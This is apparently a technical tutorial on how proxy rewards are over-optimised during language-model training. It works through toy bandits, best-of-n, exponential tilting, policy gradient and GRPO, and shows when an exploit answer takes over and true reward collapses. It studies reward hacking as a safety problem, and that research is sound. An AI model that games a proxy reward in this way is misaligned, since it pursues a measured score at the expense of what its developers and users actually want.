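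Kwa and colleagues give a similar counterexample to their own positive result. The true reward is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers whose true reward is within one unit of the average and is zero for all others. Only these near-average answers can then reach the very highest scores, and the expected true reward returns to zero.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent, and finds that the effect of a heavy tail also depends on how the two are related. In one of its examples, the true reward has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and answers with a low true reward tend to have large errors. It follows that answers with an error of x have an average true reward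 of 2/x. That is 0.2 for an error of 10 and 0.02 for an error of 100, so the highest proxy rewards go to the worst answers.

Independence is thus a much stronger assumption than it looks in code, where it takes only two calls to a random number generator. Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds for real reward models, and suspect that dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw a decline even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. They also allow that the models Gao and colleagues used may have had heavy-tailed error, or that a better search might find heavy tails in open models too.

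### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The distributions of the small model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on generated text both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the generated text, which is closer to what a policy in training would write.

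Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also ran a search that repeatedly changes tokens to raise Starling's score. The best input it found scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's ordinary output, and its natural log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain 0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33), or about 0.026 points of reward. Selecting high-scoring replies gains far more for the same KL divergence. This input therefore doesn't provide the large reward for little KL divergence that the theorem describes, although the search covered a tiny part of a space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ sequences.

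A reward model with a limited input length has finitely many inputs, so its rewards cannot, strictly speaking, have a heavy tail. But in practice we can treat them as heavy-tailed if they are large enough, often enough, to look like a sample from a heavy-tailed distribution.

Later measurements on newer reward models mostly agree. *BEACON* (2025) found that scores from a Nemotron reward model were roughly normal, with occasional low outliers, which are no use to an optimiser. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined scores from Skywork-Reward-V2 on competition mathematics. The distributions were skewed and often had several peaks, but the top 20% closely followed a normal tail in all the examples shown. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) scored 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, and the scores tended to have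 a longer tail on the low side. These scores came from a gold reward model, which stands in for the true reward, so they are evidence about V and not about the error.

Tails are hard to estimate, however. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that Kwa's team neither fitted the standard distribution for values above a high threshold nor checked whether the estimate stays stable as the threshold moves. That distribution has a shape parameter ξ, which is positive for power-law tails, zero for exponential ones and negative for bounded ones. The standard error of an estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of values above the threshold. The top 1% of 16,000 scores is 160 values, which gives a standard error of about 0.08. That is too large to reliably distinguish an exponential tail from a power law with ξ = 0.1. Even a perfect estimate of zero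 wouldn't show that the tail is light, because the lognormal distribution has a limiting shape of zero and is heavy-tailed by Kwa's definition.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, accept that open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To see what a heavy tail would do, they created one by raising each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign, then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the result under a KL penalty. The 8th power turns a score of 2 into 256 and a score of 3 into 6,561. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. When they trained a policy to attack a reward model directly, the upper tail of its scores was heavier than a normal distribution's, which is a weaker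 property than being heavy-tailed. The tail can depend on which policy writes the answers, so a measurement on ordinary replies may not hold for an optimised policy.

Raising scores to a power never changes their order, so best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, would have picked the same replies before and after. The tail of the proxy reward therefore matters for optimisers that respond to the size of a score, but for best-of-n the relevant measure is the true quality of the top-ranked replies.

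A larger limitation is that all of these studies measured the distribution of a reward and not of an error. Kwa and colleagues treat a light-tailed proxy reward as strong evidence of light-tailed error. It isn't proof, because a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed true reward could cancel out, although Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely.

### Features the proxy leaves out

A proxy can fail without noise. In the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), the world has L attributes and a person prefers more of each, but resources are too limited to provide unlimited amounts of them all. A robot keeps changing the world to increase a proxy that measures some of these attributes perfectly and leaves out the rest.

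Their example is a system that recommends content. The true reward is the sum of four things the person cares about: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four must add up to at most 100. The proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, because they are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, and shifts resources evenly.

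| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The last step raises proxy reward by 0.1 points and lowers true reward by 1.9 points. The optimiser still takes it because the neglected attributes don't affect the proxy reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the process converges, every neglected attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could reduce that attribute a little more to gain something that the proxy counts.

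That alone needn't be a disaster, and here the damage stops at 14.1. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for instance, if three things are true:

- the attributes contribute separately to both the true reward and the use of resources;
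- each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources;
- the true reward gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

A two-attribute notebook can satisfy all three. Let a be the attribute the proxy includes and b the one it omits, with a + b at most 0, and let the true reward be −exp(−a) − exp(−b). The true reward is −3.1 at a = −1 and b = 1. It rises to −2 when both are 0, then drops to −20 at a = 3 and b = −3, and to −148 at a = 5 and b = −5. If the true reward were a + b, it would stay at 0 along this path. The fall therefore depends on diminishing returns as well as on the omission, and an author who makes everything linear for convenience will miss it.

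The result holds for any optimiser that pushes the proxy to its limit, but it doesn't cover one that stops early. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a proxy containing the attributes that currently matter most raises the true reward for a while, if the robot wastes nothing. In the two-attribute example, counting only a is the right choice until a reaches 0. A person who can then stop the robot or replace the proxy avoids the fall in true reward.

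This kind of error is hard to detect in advance. If the reference policy's answers hardly differ in the neglected attribute, the proxy ranks them almost perfectly, so studying their tails will not reveal the problem.

### Matching the error to a real proxy

**A length bias** is the simplest case because its error is a systematic function of the answer. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a misspecified reward is a weighted sum of a true part and a spurious part, and length can serve as the spurious part. Let L be a reply's length in hundreds of words, let its true reward be 2L − L², which is highest at 100 words, and let the proxy add a bonus of b × L. Optimising the proxy gives a length of 1 + b/2, where the true reward is 1 − b²/4. At b = 0.2, the reply has 110 words and its true reward is 1% below the maximum, while at b = 2 it has 200 words and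 a true reward of zero.

Extra length biases the proxy reward in the same direction every time, so random noise would be a poor model of this error. To estimate the bias b, a researcher can take existing replies, lengthen them without adding information, and have both the reward model and human judges score them again. Subtracting the rise in the human score from the rise in the proxy reward, then dividing by the added length, gives b. The lengthened replies should be as long as those an optimised policy would write, since b may be different at that length.

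A test suite that returns only pass or fail has errors of −1, 0 or 1, so the errors can't be heavy-tailed. Suppose 20% of a model's programs are correct and pass, 5% are wrong but pass, and the rest fail. Best-of-n raises the share of correct programs from 20% towards 80% and never lowers it, because no exploit can outscore a correct program. Multiplying each program's probability by a function of its score doesn't lower this share either, since it treats all passing programs alike.

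A notebook like this can show a decline only if a wrong program can outscore a correct one. For example, the proxy could be the share of ten tests passed, with a mistake in one of the tests. A correct program then passes nine, while a program that has memorised the expected outputs passes all ten. Checking a sample of passing programs by hand, or with tests never used in training, estimates the rate of false passes. If there are none among 300, the rate is probably below 1%, but a much rarer exploit can still become dominant if the optimiser favours it.

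A learned reward model probably combines several kinds of error. Gaussian noise reasonably describes the upper tail of scores on ordinary replies, but that doesn't justify assuming the noise is independent. A more realistic toy simulation would add a systematic bias for some feature and give the noise a larger variance for unusual replies.

A researcher can justify the choice of error by plotting average true reward against proxy reward for many replies to the same prompt. If the error is independent and Gaussian, the plot should be a straight line with slope Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)). A line that flattens at the top suggests a saturating benefit or an error with a heavier tail than the true reward's. Heavy-tailed error alone can also make the line turn down towards the average true reward of all the replies, but a fall below that average suggests that the error depends on the answer. Human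 scores can be noisy, as long as the noise averages out at each level of the proxy. The top of the plot needs the most data, because even a sample of 8,192 replies has only about eight in the top 0.1%, where best-of-1,000 usually picks. The researcher also has to repeat the measurement on replies from a partly optimised policy, which may have found errors that the reference policy almost never makes.

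## Choosing the optimiser: selection, exact tilting or policy gradient

Two notebooks that use the same rewards can lead to opposite conclusions if their optimisers differ. A bandit with three possible answers is enough to show this.

| Answer | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 2 | −1 |

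The proxy equals the true reward on about 99.9% of the reference policy's outputs, and both rewards start at an average of about 0.10. The exploit has the highest proxy reward, so every optimiser in this section ends up at the exploit unless it is restrained or stopped. The optimisers differ in how much true reward they reach first and in how long the exploit takes to dominate their outputs.

### Selection with best-of-n

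Best-of-n returns an ordinary answer only if all n draws are ordinary, which has probability 0.9ⁿ. It returns the exploit if at least one draw finds it, which has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The good answer has the remaining probability, 0.999ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves the general rule for any finite set of answers with distinct rewards. The probability of returning a given answer is the nth power of the chance that a single draw scores no higher than that answer, minus the nth power of the chance that a single draw scores strictly lower.

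| n | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | Exact KL (nats) | ln n − (n−1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.83 | 0.78 | 1.42 | 1.84 |
| 38 | 3.7% | 1.02 | 0.91 | 2.19 | 2.66 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.10 | 0.81 | 2.44 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1.63 | −0.26 | 4.56 | 5.91 |

The true reward peaks at n = 38 and falls to zero at about n = 693, where the exploit has a 50% chance of appearing.

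The last column gives the formula that most papers use for the KL divergence of best-of-n. We can derive it by ranking all possible answers by proxy reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a draw from the reference policy is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of n draws then has density n × uⁿ⁻¹ at position u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n draws, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n.

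This derivation treats every answer as a single point on the scale. In the bandit, the ordinary answer covers 90% of the scale, so best-of-n often chooses between identical draws. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula then gives only an upper bound on the divergence. In their simplest example, with two equally likely answers, the exact divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

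They also show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For free-form text whose most likely reply has a probability of one in a billion, that is at most 0.002 nats at n = 1,000, so the formula is safe to use. Multiple-choice questions, short numerical answers and most notebooks don't have this guarantee of a small error. Notebook authors can calculate the exact value from the probabilities, and should, because an error in the KL divergence shifts the whole curve sideways.

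### Exact tilting

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which the example of light-tailed error relied on, has a short derivation in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026). With U for the proxy reward and β for the penalty per nat, as before, the objective is

Σ π(y) U(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

= β Σ π(y) ln( π_ref(y) exp(U(y)/β) / π(y) )

The numerator inside the logarithm is not a probability distribution because it doesn't sum to 1. Let Z be its sum over all answers, and let π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(U(y)/β) / Z. The objective becomes

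β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only if π equals π*, so the optimum is π*. This reweighting is called exponential tilting. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(U/β) as the evidence. On that reading, a high proxy reward counts as evidence for an answer, whether or not the proxy is reliable.

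Calling 1/β the strength of the tilting, the bandit gives:

| Strength | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 76.5% | 22.9% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 53.4% | 43.4% | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 60.4% | 12.3% | 0.85 | 0.48 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 9.7% | 58.2% | 32.1% | 1.22 | 0.26 | 2.67 |
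| 5 | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.6% | 1.56 | −0.19 | 4.18 |

In the row for strength 3, the three weights are 0.9, 0.099 × e³ = 1.99 and 0.001 × e⁶ = 0.40, and dividing each by their sum, 3.29, gives the percentages. The objective is 0.85 − 1.36/3 = 0.40, which equals β ln Z. A policy that always gave the good answer would have a true reward of 1 but would score only 0.23 on this objective.

Under tilting, the true reward never rises above 0.49, while best-of-n reaches 0.91. The gap remains at equal KL divergence: at 2.19 nats, where best-of-n peaks, tilting's true reward is only 0.37. Its proxy reward is higher (1.10 against 1.02) because tilting gives the highest proxy reward possible for a given KL divergence. Best-of-n can't multiply any answer's probability by more than n, so at n = 38 the exploit's probability stays below 3.8%. Tilting to the same KL divergence multiplies the exploit's original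 probability by more than 240.

Whether best-of-n or tilting is safer depends on how far the exploit outscores the good answer on the proxy, a number that a notebook author usually invents. If the exploit's proxy reward were 1.1 instead of 2, best-of-n would behave exactly as before, because the ranking would be the same. But tilting would barely distinguish the exploit from the good answer, and at strength 10 the true reward would be 0.95, at a KL divergence of 2.31 nats. If the exploit's proxy reward were 4, tilting at strength 3 would already produce 98% exploits.

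Some theoretical work makes an assumption that hides this difference. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study a variant of best-of-n that draws a random number of answers. They show that it comes within 0.007 nats of exact tilting at the same average proxy reward, if proxy rewards are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. They regard this assumption as nearly harmless because each score can be replaced with its rank. But that replacement changes exact tilting, because it removes the gaps between scores that made the two optimisers give different results in the bandit.

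Khalaf and colleagues also state that, for both methods, the true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once as optimisation increases. Their theorem covers any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. It fails, for example, if the exploit has a true reward of 0 and there is a fourth answer with a probability of one in a million, the highest proxy reward and a true reward of 1. Under best-of-n, the average true reward is then 0.94 at n = 38, 0.01 at n = 10,000 and above 0.99 at n = 10 million. The claim holds if, when answers are ordered by increasing proxy reward, their true reward changes direction at most once. The original bandit meets that condition, but nobody knows whether a real reward model does.

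Exact tilting takes one line of code in a notebook, but it is infeasible with a language model. Khalaf and colleagues explain that choosing even the next token would require a sum over every possible continuation. Tilting therefore describes where penalised training would end up if it ran to completion.

### Policy gradient on the same bandit

Policy gradient gives each answer a logit, a number that the softmax function turns into a probability by exponentiating and rescaling. With exact gradients, Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, write the rate of change of a logit as

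probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

The term in brackets is the answer's advantage. At the start, the average proxy reward is 0.101, so the good answer's logit grows at 0.099 × 0.899 = 0.089 and the exploit's logit grows at 0.001 × 1.899 = 0.0019. The good answer's first step is about 47 times as large as the exploit's, even though the exploit has twice the proxy reward.

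Real training has to estimate the gradient from samples. The standard estimator, described in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021), raises each sampled answer's logit in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, and slightly lowers the other answers' logits. A batch of 64 answers from the reference policy has only a 6% chance of containing the exploit. If it does, an update with a learning rate of 1 raises the exploit's logit by about 0.03.

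Here is the run with exact gradients, a learning rate of 1 and no KL penalty.

| Step | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 0.10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 91% | 0.10% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.03% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 7,000 | 99.98% | 0.01% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| about 14,050 | about 10% | about 90% | 1.9 | −0.8 |

Two people with correct code could reach different conclusions. One who stopped after 100 steps, or even 10,000, would report that the proxy is harmless and that both rewards rise together, while one who computed the exact optimum at strength 5 would report that the policy produces exploits 59% of the time.

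*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives a change of variables that lets us calculate the late takeover without running a simulation. For each answer, let v = exp(−logit). Then v changes at a rate equal to minus the answer's advantage divided by a total that is the same for every answer. Because the three proxy rewards are equally spaced, v(ordinary) − 2v(good) + v(exploit) stays constant. The sum of the logits is also constant, so the product of the three v values never changes. If the logits start as the logarithms of the probabilities, the values of v start at 1.11, 10.1 and 1,000.

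These two constants determine the whole path, and they stay the same if the ordinary answer and the exploit trade places. So the second half of the run is the first half in reverse, with those two answers swapped. The good answer rises from 10% to 90% in the first 14 steps and loses that share to the exploit in about the last 14, with almost no warning in between.

The waiting time is roughly

π_ref(ordinary) × π_ref(good) / (6 × π_ref(exploit)²)

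Whether an exploit is too rare to matter depends on the optimiser. If the exploit were ten times rarer, policy gradient would take about a hundred times longer, or 1.5 million steps. Best-of-n would need ten times as many samples for the exploit to reach the same share, and tilting would need only 2.3 more units of strength to bring it level with the good answer.

### Why the run stalls on the good answer

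Mei and Osband call the underlying mechanism self-trapping. Near the end of the first 100 steps, ordinary answers still make up 0.6% of the output and exploits 0.03%. The ordinary answers pull the average reward below 1, so the good answer still has a positive advantage, and its high probability barely scales down the resulting growth. The exploit has a much larger advantage, but its tiny probability greatly slows its growth. The exploit gains on the good answer only once it is at least half as common as the ordinary answer, at around step 3,600.

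In their example, three answers have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. Policy gradient drifts towards the second-best answer and needs over 7,000 iterations to escape. Similarly, the earlier *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an upper bound on the reward shortfall after t steps that is proportional to 1/(t × c²), where c is the lowest probability that the best answer has had so far. In the bandit, the exploit's probability falls to 0.008%, so the bound only becomes useful after a very large number of steps.

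Mei and Osband treat the trap as a defect and propose a fix that weights each answer's update by its advantage and by how surprising the answer is. With this fix, the policy escapes the trap much faster. In their examples, the highest-scoring answer is also the best one. If the highest-scoring answer is an exploit, the same fix makes the policy hack sooner.

Natural policy gradient avoids the trap because it measures step size by the change in the policy's probabilities, while ordinary policy gradient measures it by the change in logits. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the natural update for softmax policies, which multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of the learning rate times the answer's value. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives the same rule. Each step therefore tilts the policy a little further, and the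 total strength is the learning rate times the number of steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, the policy reaches strength 5 after 50 steps, and 59% of its answers are exploits. Two notebooks labelled "policy gradient" can therefore produce very different results after the same number of steps if one uses the ordinary version and the other the natural one.

In this bandit, a KL penalty limits how far hacking can go but also makes it happen sooner. With β = 0.2, ordinary policy gradient moves towards the tilted policy of strength 5. It still moves to the good answer first, but the penalty on that answer grows as it becomes more common. Once good answers reach about 94%, their reward after the penalty is no better than an ordinary answer's, so the presence of ordinary answers no longer gives good answers an advantage. The exploit then takes over after several hundred steps instead of 14,000,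 though a run of 100 steps would still look safe.

### Which errors matter to policy gradient

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* uses the logit equation to classify proxy errors. A benign error has a negligible effect on training, a harmful one lowers the true reward or slows its growth, and a beneficial one speeds up that growth. An error's class depends on both the starting policy and the reward.

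The most familiar harmful error in a proxy reward is scoring an exploit above the best answer. A less obvious error is giving a bad answer a mediocre reward, above the policy's starting average but below the reward for the best answer. If the policy starts out producing the bad answer more often than the best one, it can stall on the bad answer for a long time without hacking the reward in the usual sense.

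An error in an answer's proxy reward is usually benign if that reward is still below the starting average. Under policy gradient, such an answer has a negative advantage from the first step, and the average only rises. The same argument applies to tilting but not to best-of-n. Suppose 90% of answers score 0, a bad answer with a 5% share scores 0.05, and the remaining 5% score 2. The bad answer is below the average of 0.1025, yet best-of-2 nearly doubles its share, to 9.25%, because it outranks the answers that score 0.

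Surprisingly, an error in the proxy can help when a mediocre answer is much more common than the best one. Optimising the true reward can then stall on the mediocre answer, while a proxy that wrongly gives that answer a low reward leads the policy directly to the best one. The main theorem bounds the time needed to reach a high true reward as the best answer's starting probability p shrinks. This time is at least a constant times p^(−14/13) without the error and at most a constant times 1/p with it, so the difference can be arbitrarily long.

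That is a proof of existence more than a practical forecast. The ratio of the two bounds grows only as p^(−1/13), so the best answer would have to become ten trillion times rarer for the guaranteed ratio to grow tenfold. The actual effect can be much larger. In the three-answer bandit, reducing the good answer's proxy reward from 1 to 0 cuts the exploit's takeover from 14,000 steps to about 300. (The bandit lies outside the theorem's conditions, which require bad answers to start with at most a tenth of the probability.)

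In this example, the proxy gives the good answer a mediocre score and gives an exploit the highest score, so stalling at the good answer keeps the true reward high. If the proxy's highest-scoring answer were also the best one, stalling at a mediocre answer would keep the true reward below its maximum.

### How far the guarantee for improbable answers reaches

A second benign error is a wrong reward for an answer that the starting policy almost never gives. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* concludes that such an error has a negligible effect on the outcome of policy gradient. The bandit's exploit seems to be such an error, and the conclusion holds for the first 14,000 steps but fails badly after that.

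The theorem does contain a time limit. Consider one policy trained on the proxy and another trained on the true reward, from the same start. Their total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities) stays at or below ε up to time T if the wrongly scored answers start with a total probability of at most

2ε / (Δ × exp(10 B² T))

Here Δ is the largest error among those answers, B is the length of the longest feature vector (1 when every answer has its own logit), and T is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The theorem assumes rewards between −1 and 1, so the bandit's rewards must be halved. This makes Δ equal to 1.5 and doubles the time each original step represents.

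For ε = 0.05, the guarantee after one step requires the exploit's initial probability to be below about one in 7 billion. After ten steps, the limit is about 10⁻⁸⁸. In this run the exploit starts at one in a thousand, so the guarantee no longer applies before the first step is complete. The bound is far too pessimistic about the first 14,000 steps, but because it is exponential, it gives no guarantee over long training, and the run shows that none should be expected.

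A small learning rate helps by keeping T small, but long feature vectors hurt because B is squared. The practical course for a notebook author is to report how long the simulation ran alongside any claim that rare exploits are harmless, and to compute the tilted policy to check where training is heading.

### What the bandit simplifies

The paper lists three simplifications in its theory, but reports that the theory's insights carried over to experiments with language models. All three simplifications also apply to the bandit.

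The policy is a softmax over fixed feature vectors, and the main theorem makes these vectors perpendicular, so learning about one answer does not affect the logits of the others. A neural network shares its parameters across answers. In the general equation, the change in an answer's logit also includes every other answer's update, multiplied by the similarity of their features. Suppose the features of the exploit and the good answer have a similarity of 0.5, perhaps because both answers are long and confident. The exploit's first step then increases from 0.0019 to 0.0019 + 0.5 × 0.089, which is about 24 times as large. The logit of an exploit that resembles good answers can therefore rise even if the policy never samples it. In a more realistic notebook, I would change the assumption of perpendicular features first.

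With exact gradients, every answer contributes its exact share to each update, as in the theory. With sampled batches of 64, about 30% of runs never draw the exploit in the first 14 steps, so a single run is weak evidence about what training does on average.

A single-prompt simulation differs from real training, which covers many prompts with one set of parameters. An exploit that is rare on one prompt may be common on another, and the policy can learn it there first.

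### What PPO and GRPO add

Developers rarely use plain policy gradient on language models. Two common methods are Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), which usually estimates advantages using a second network, and Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that both methods optimise surrogates that only approximate the penalised objective, so they need not end at the tilted policy.

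**Dividing by the standard deviation** weakens the trap. If a policy has settled on the good answer and a group of 64 contains 63 good answers and one exploit, the exploit's plain advantage is 0.98. The group's standard deviation is 0.12, so the exploit's normalised advantage is √63, or 7.9. It would still be 7.9 if the exploit outscored the good answer by only 0.001. On the bandit, I estimate that the exploit takes over in under 2,000 steps with this normalisation, compared with about 14,000 without it. In the limit of very large groups, it would take about 300 steps.

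**The penalty** in GRPO differs as well. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analyse the policies at which GRPO's updates would leave the policy unchanged, ignoring clipping. They find that its penalty behaves essentially like the KL divergence in the reverse direction, from the reference policy to the new one. For large groups, setting the derivative of their objective to zero gives

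π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − A(y)/β)

where A(y) is the normalised advantage under the final policy. For the bandit with β = 1/3, the solution is 8.6% ordinary, 1.9% good and 89.6% exploit. Exact tilting with the same β gives 12.3% exploit. The true reward is −0.88 in one case and 0.48 in the other, so a notebook that uses tilting as a stand-in for GRPO can get even the sign wrong. Vojnovic and Yun show that removing the division by the standard deviation and using the usual KL divergence would together restore the tilted form.

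**Clipping** limits how much a single update can change a probability. *DAPO* (2025) points out that, with the usual setting of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. If the same limit applied to whole answers, the exploit would need at least 35 updates to grow from 0.1% to 59%. That delay is modest, and a reply's total probability can rise much faster because each of its many tokens has its own limit. *DAPO* raises the upper limit so that training can reinforce unlikely but useful tokens, but this also allows the probability of unlikely exploits to increase more per update.

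Pass-or-fail rewards require another adjustment. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO with a noisy test by dividing answers into correct and incorrect. In this model, accuracy rises to 100% if correct answers pass the test at a higher rate than incorrect ones, and falls to zero if they pass at a lower rate.

That result holds only if the two pass rates stay fixed, but exploits can raise the pass rate of wrong programs. Suppose 95% of correct programs pass, 5% of ordinary wrong programs pass, and 1% of wrong programs use an exploit that always passes. The pass rate for correct programs starts 0.89 above the rate for wrong ones, which predicts success. But training reinforces programs that pass, so exploits make up a growing share of the wrong ones. If nearly all wrong programs became exploits, the difference would be −0.05. A notebook with only two kinds of answer can't reproduce this change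 of sign, because the simulation needs at least one wrong answer that the test rejects and another that it rewards.

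## Running the simulation and reading its curves

Once an author has chosen the rewards, the error and the optimiser, drawing the curves takes a few more lines of code. It is harder to tell which features of the curves are findings and which reflect those choices. A new toy model with one adjustable number helps to separate the two.

Most answers in this toy simulation are ordinary, with a true reward drawn from a standard normal distribution and a proxy reward equal to it. With probability p, the reference policy instead produces an exploit with a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −2. The optimiser is best-of-n.

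### Writing the prediction down first

An ordinary answer practically never scores 10, so best-of-n returns the exploit whenever it draws one. The chance of drawing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. If m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, the average true reward is

(1 − p)ⁿ × m(n) − 2 × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

For p = 0.01 and n = 16, that is 0.851 × 1.77 − 2 × 0.149 = 1.21.

| Exploit probability p | n = 16 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | Highest true reward | n at the peak |
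|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.21 | −0.35 | −2.00 | 1.22 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 1.71 | 2.08 | −0.07 | 2.09 | about 80 |
| 0.0001 | 1.76 | 2.46 | 2.74 | 2.79 | about 600 |

The curve has this shape because extra draws improve the best ordinary answer more and more slowly, while each one cuts the chance of avoiding the exploit by the same factor. For any p below about 0.22, the true reward therefore rises at first and eventually falls to −2. The choice of p also determines where the reward peaks. Each tenfold cut in p makes the n at the peak six or seven times larger, and two successive cuts move the peak from 1.6 nats of KL divergence to 3.4 and then 5.4. Since an author can match the peak to a published curve just by choosing p, a match would be no evidence about the system behind that curve.

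This freedom is the main reason to write the prediction down before running the simulation. A useful prediction gives the curve's shape, a range for the peak and a result that would count against it. For p = 0.001, the prediction might be that the true reward peaks between n = 50 and n = 130 and is below zero at n = 1,000. The author should also fix the range of the sweep and the number of runs in advance, because stopping at a convenient point can hide a fall in the true reward or make one appear.

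In this toy, the formula gives the whole curve, so a simulation can only test the code. Simulation adds information when the curve is too hard to calculate, for example because a network learns the proxy from data or the optimiser estimates its gradient from samples.

### Sweeping the strength and choosing the number of runs

The bottom row of the table appears to be still rising at n = 1,000, but it peaked earlier, between two columns. Doubling n at each step of a sweep leaves smaller gaps between the values tested. The sweep also has to go far enough. With p = 0.0001, a sweep that ends at n = 100 would miss the fall, just as 10,000 steps of policy gradient were too few to show the exploit taking over in the three-answer bandit.

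Results vary widely between runs near a collapse. At p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, a single run returns either the exploit or an ordinary answer worth about 3.2, so the average of −0.07 isn't typical of either outcome. The standard deviation between runs is about 2.5, so averaging 100 runs gives a standard error of 0.25, and reducing that to 0.025 takes 10,000 runs.

A run usually starts from a seed, the number that fixes its random draws. To detect a difference Δ between two settings 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, each setting needs about

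15.7 × (standard deviation between seeds / Δ)²

seeds. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning on language models, the standard deviation between seeds is about 5 percentage points. Demonstrating a gain of 5 points then takes 16 seeds per setting, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99, which almost nobody runs. Notebook runs are cheap enough that their authors can afford thousands.

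With only a few seeds, even the error bars are unreliable. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports that the half-width of the 95% confidence interval averaged about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. It warns that a task can look settled with few seeds even when it isn't, and that the interval may give no sign of this. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) tested bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the existing runs, and concluded that they need at least 100 seeds per algorithm and environment.

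Individual runs can differ widely even when the interval around their mean is narrow. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends tolerance intervals, which describe the spread of the runs, when more than the average matters. If half the runs collapse and half don't, the average shows a gentle decline that no run followed. Plotting twenty individual runs in grey behind the average often reveals this split.

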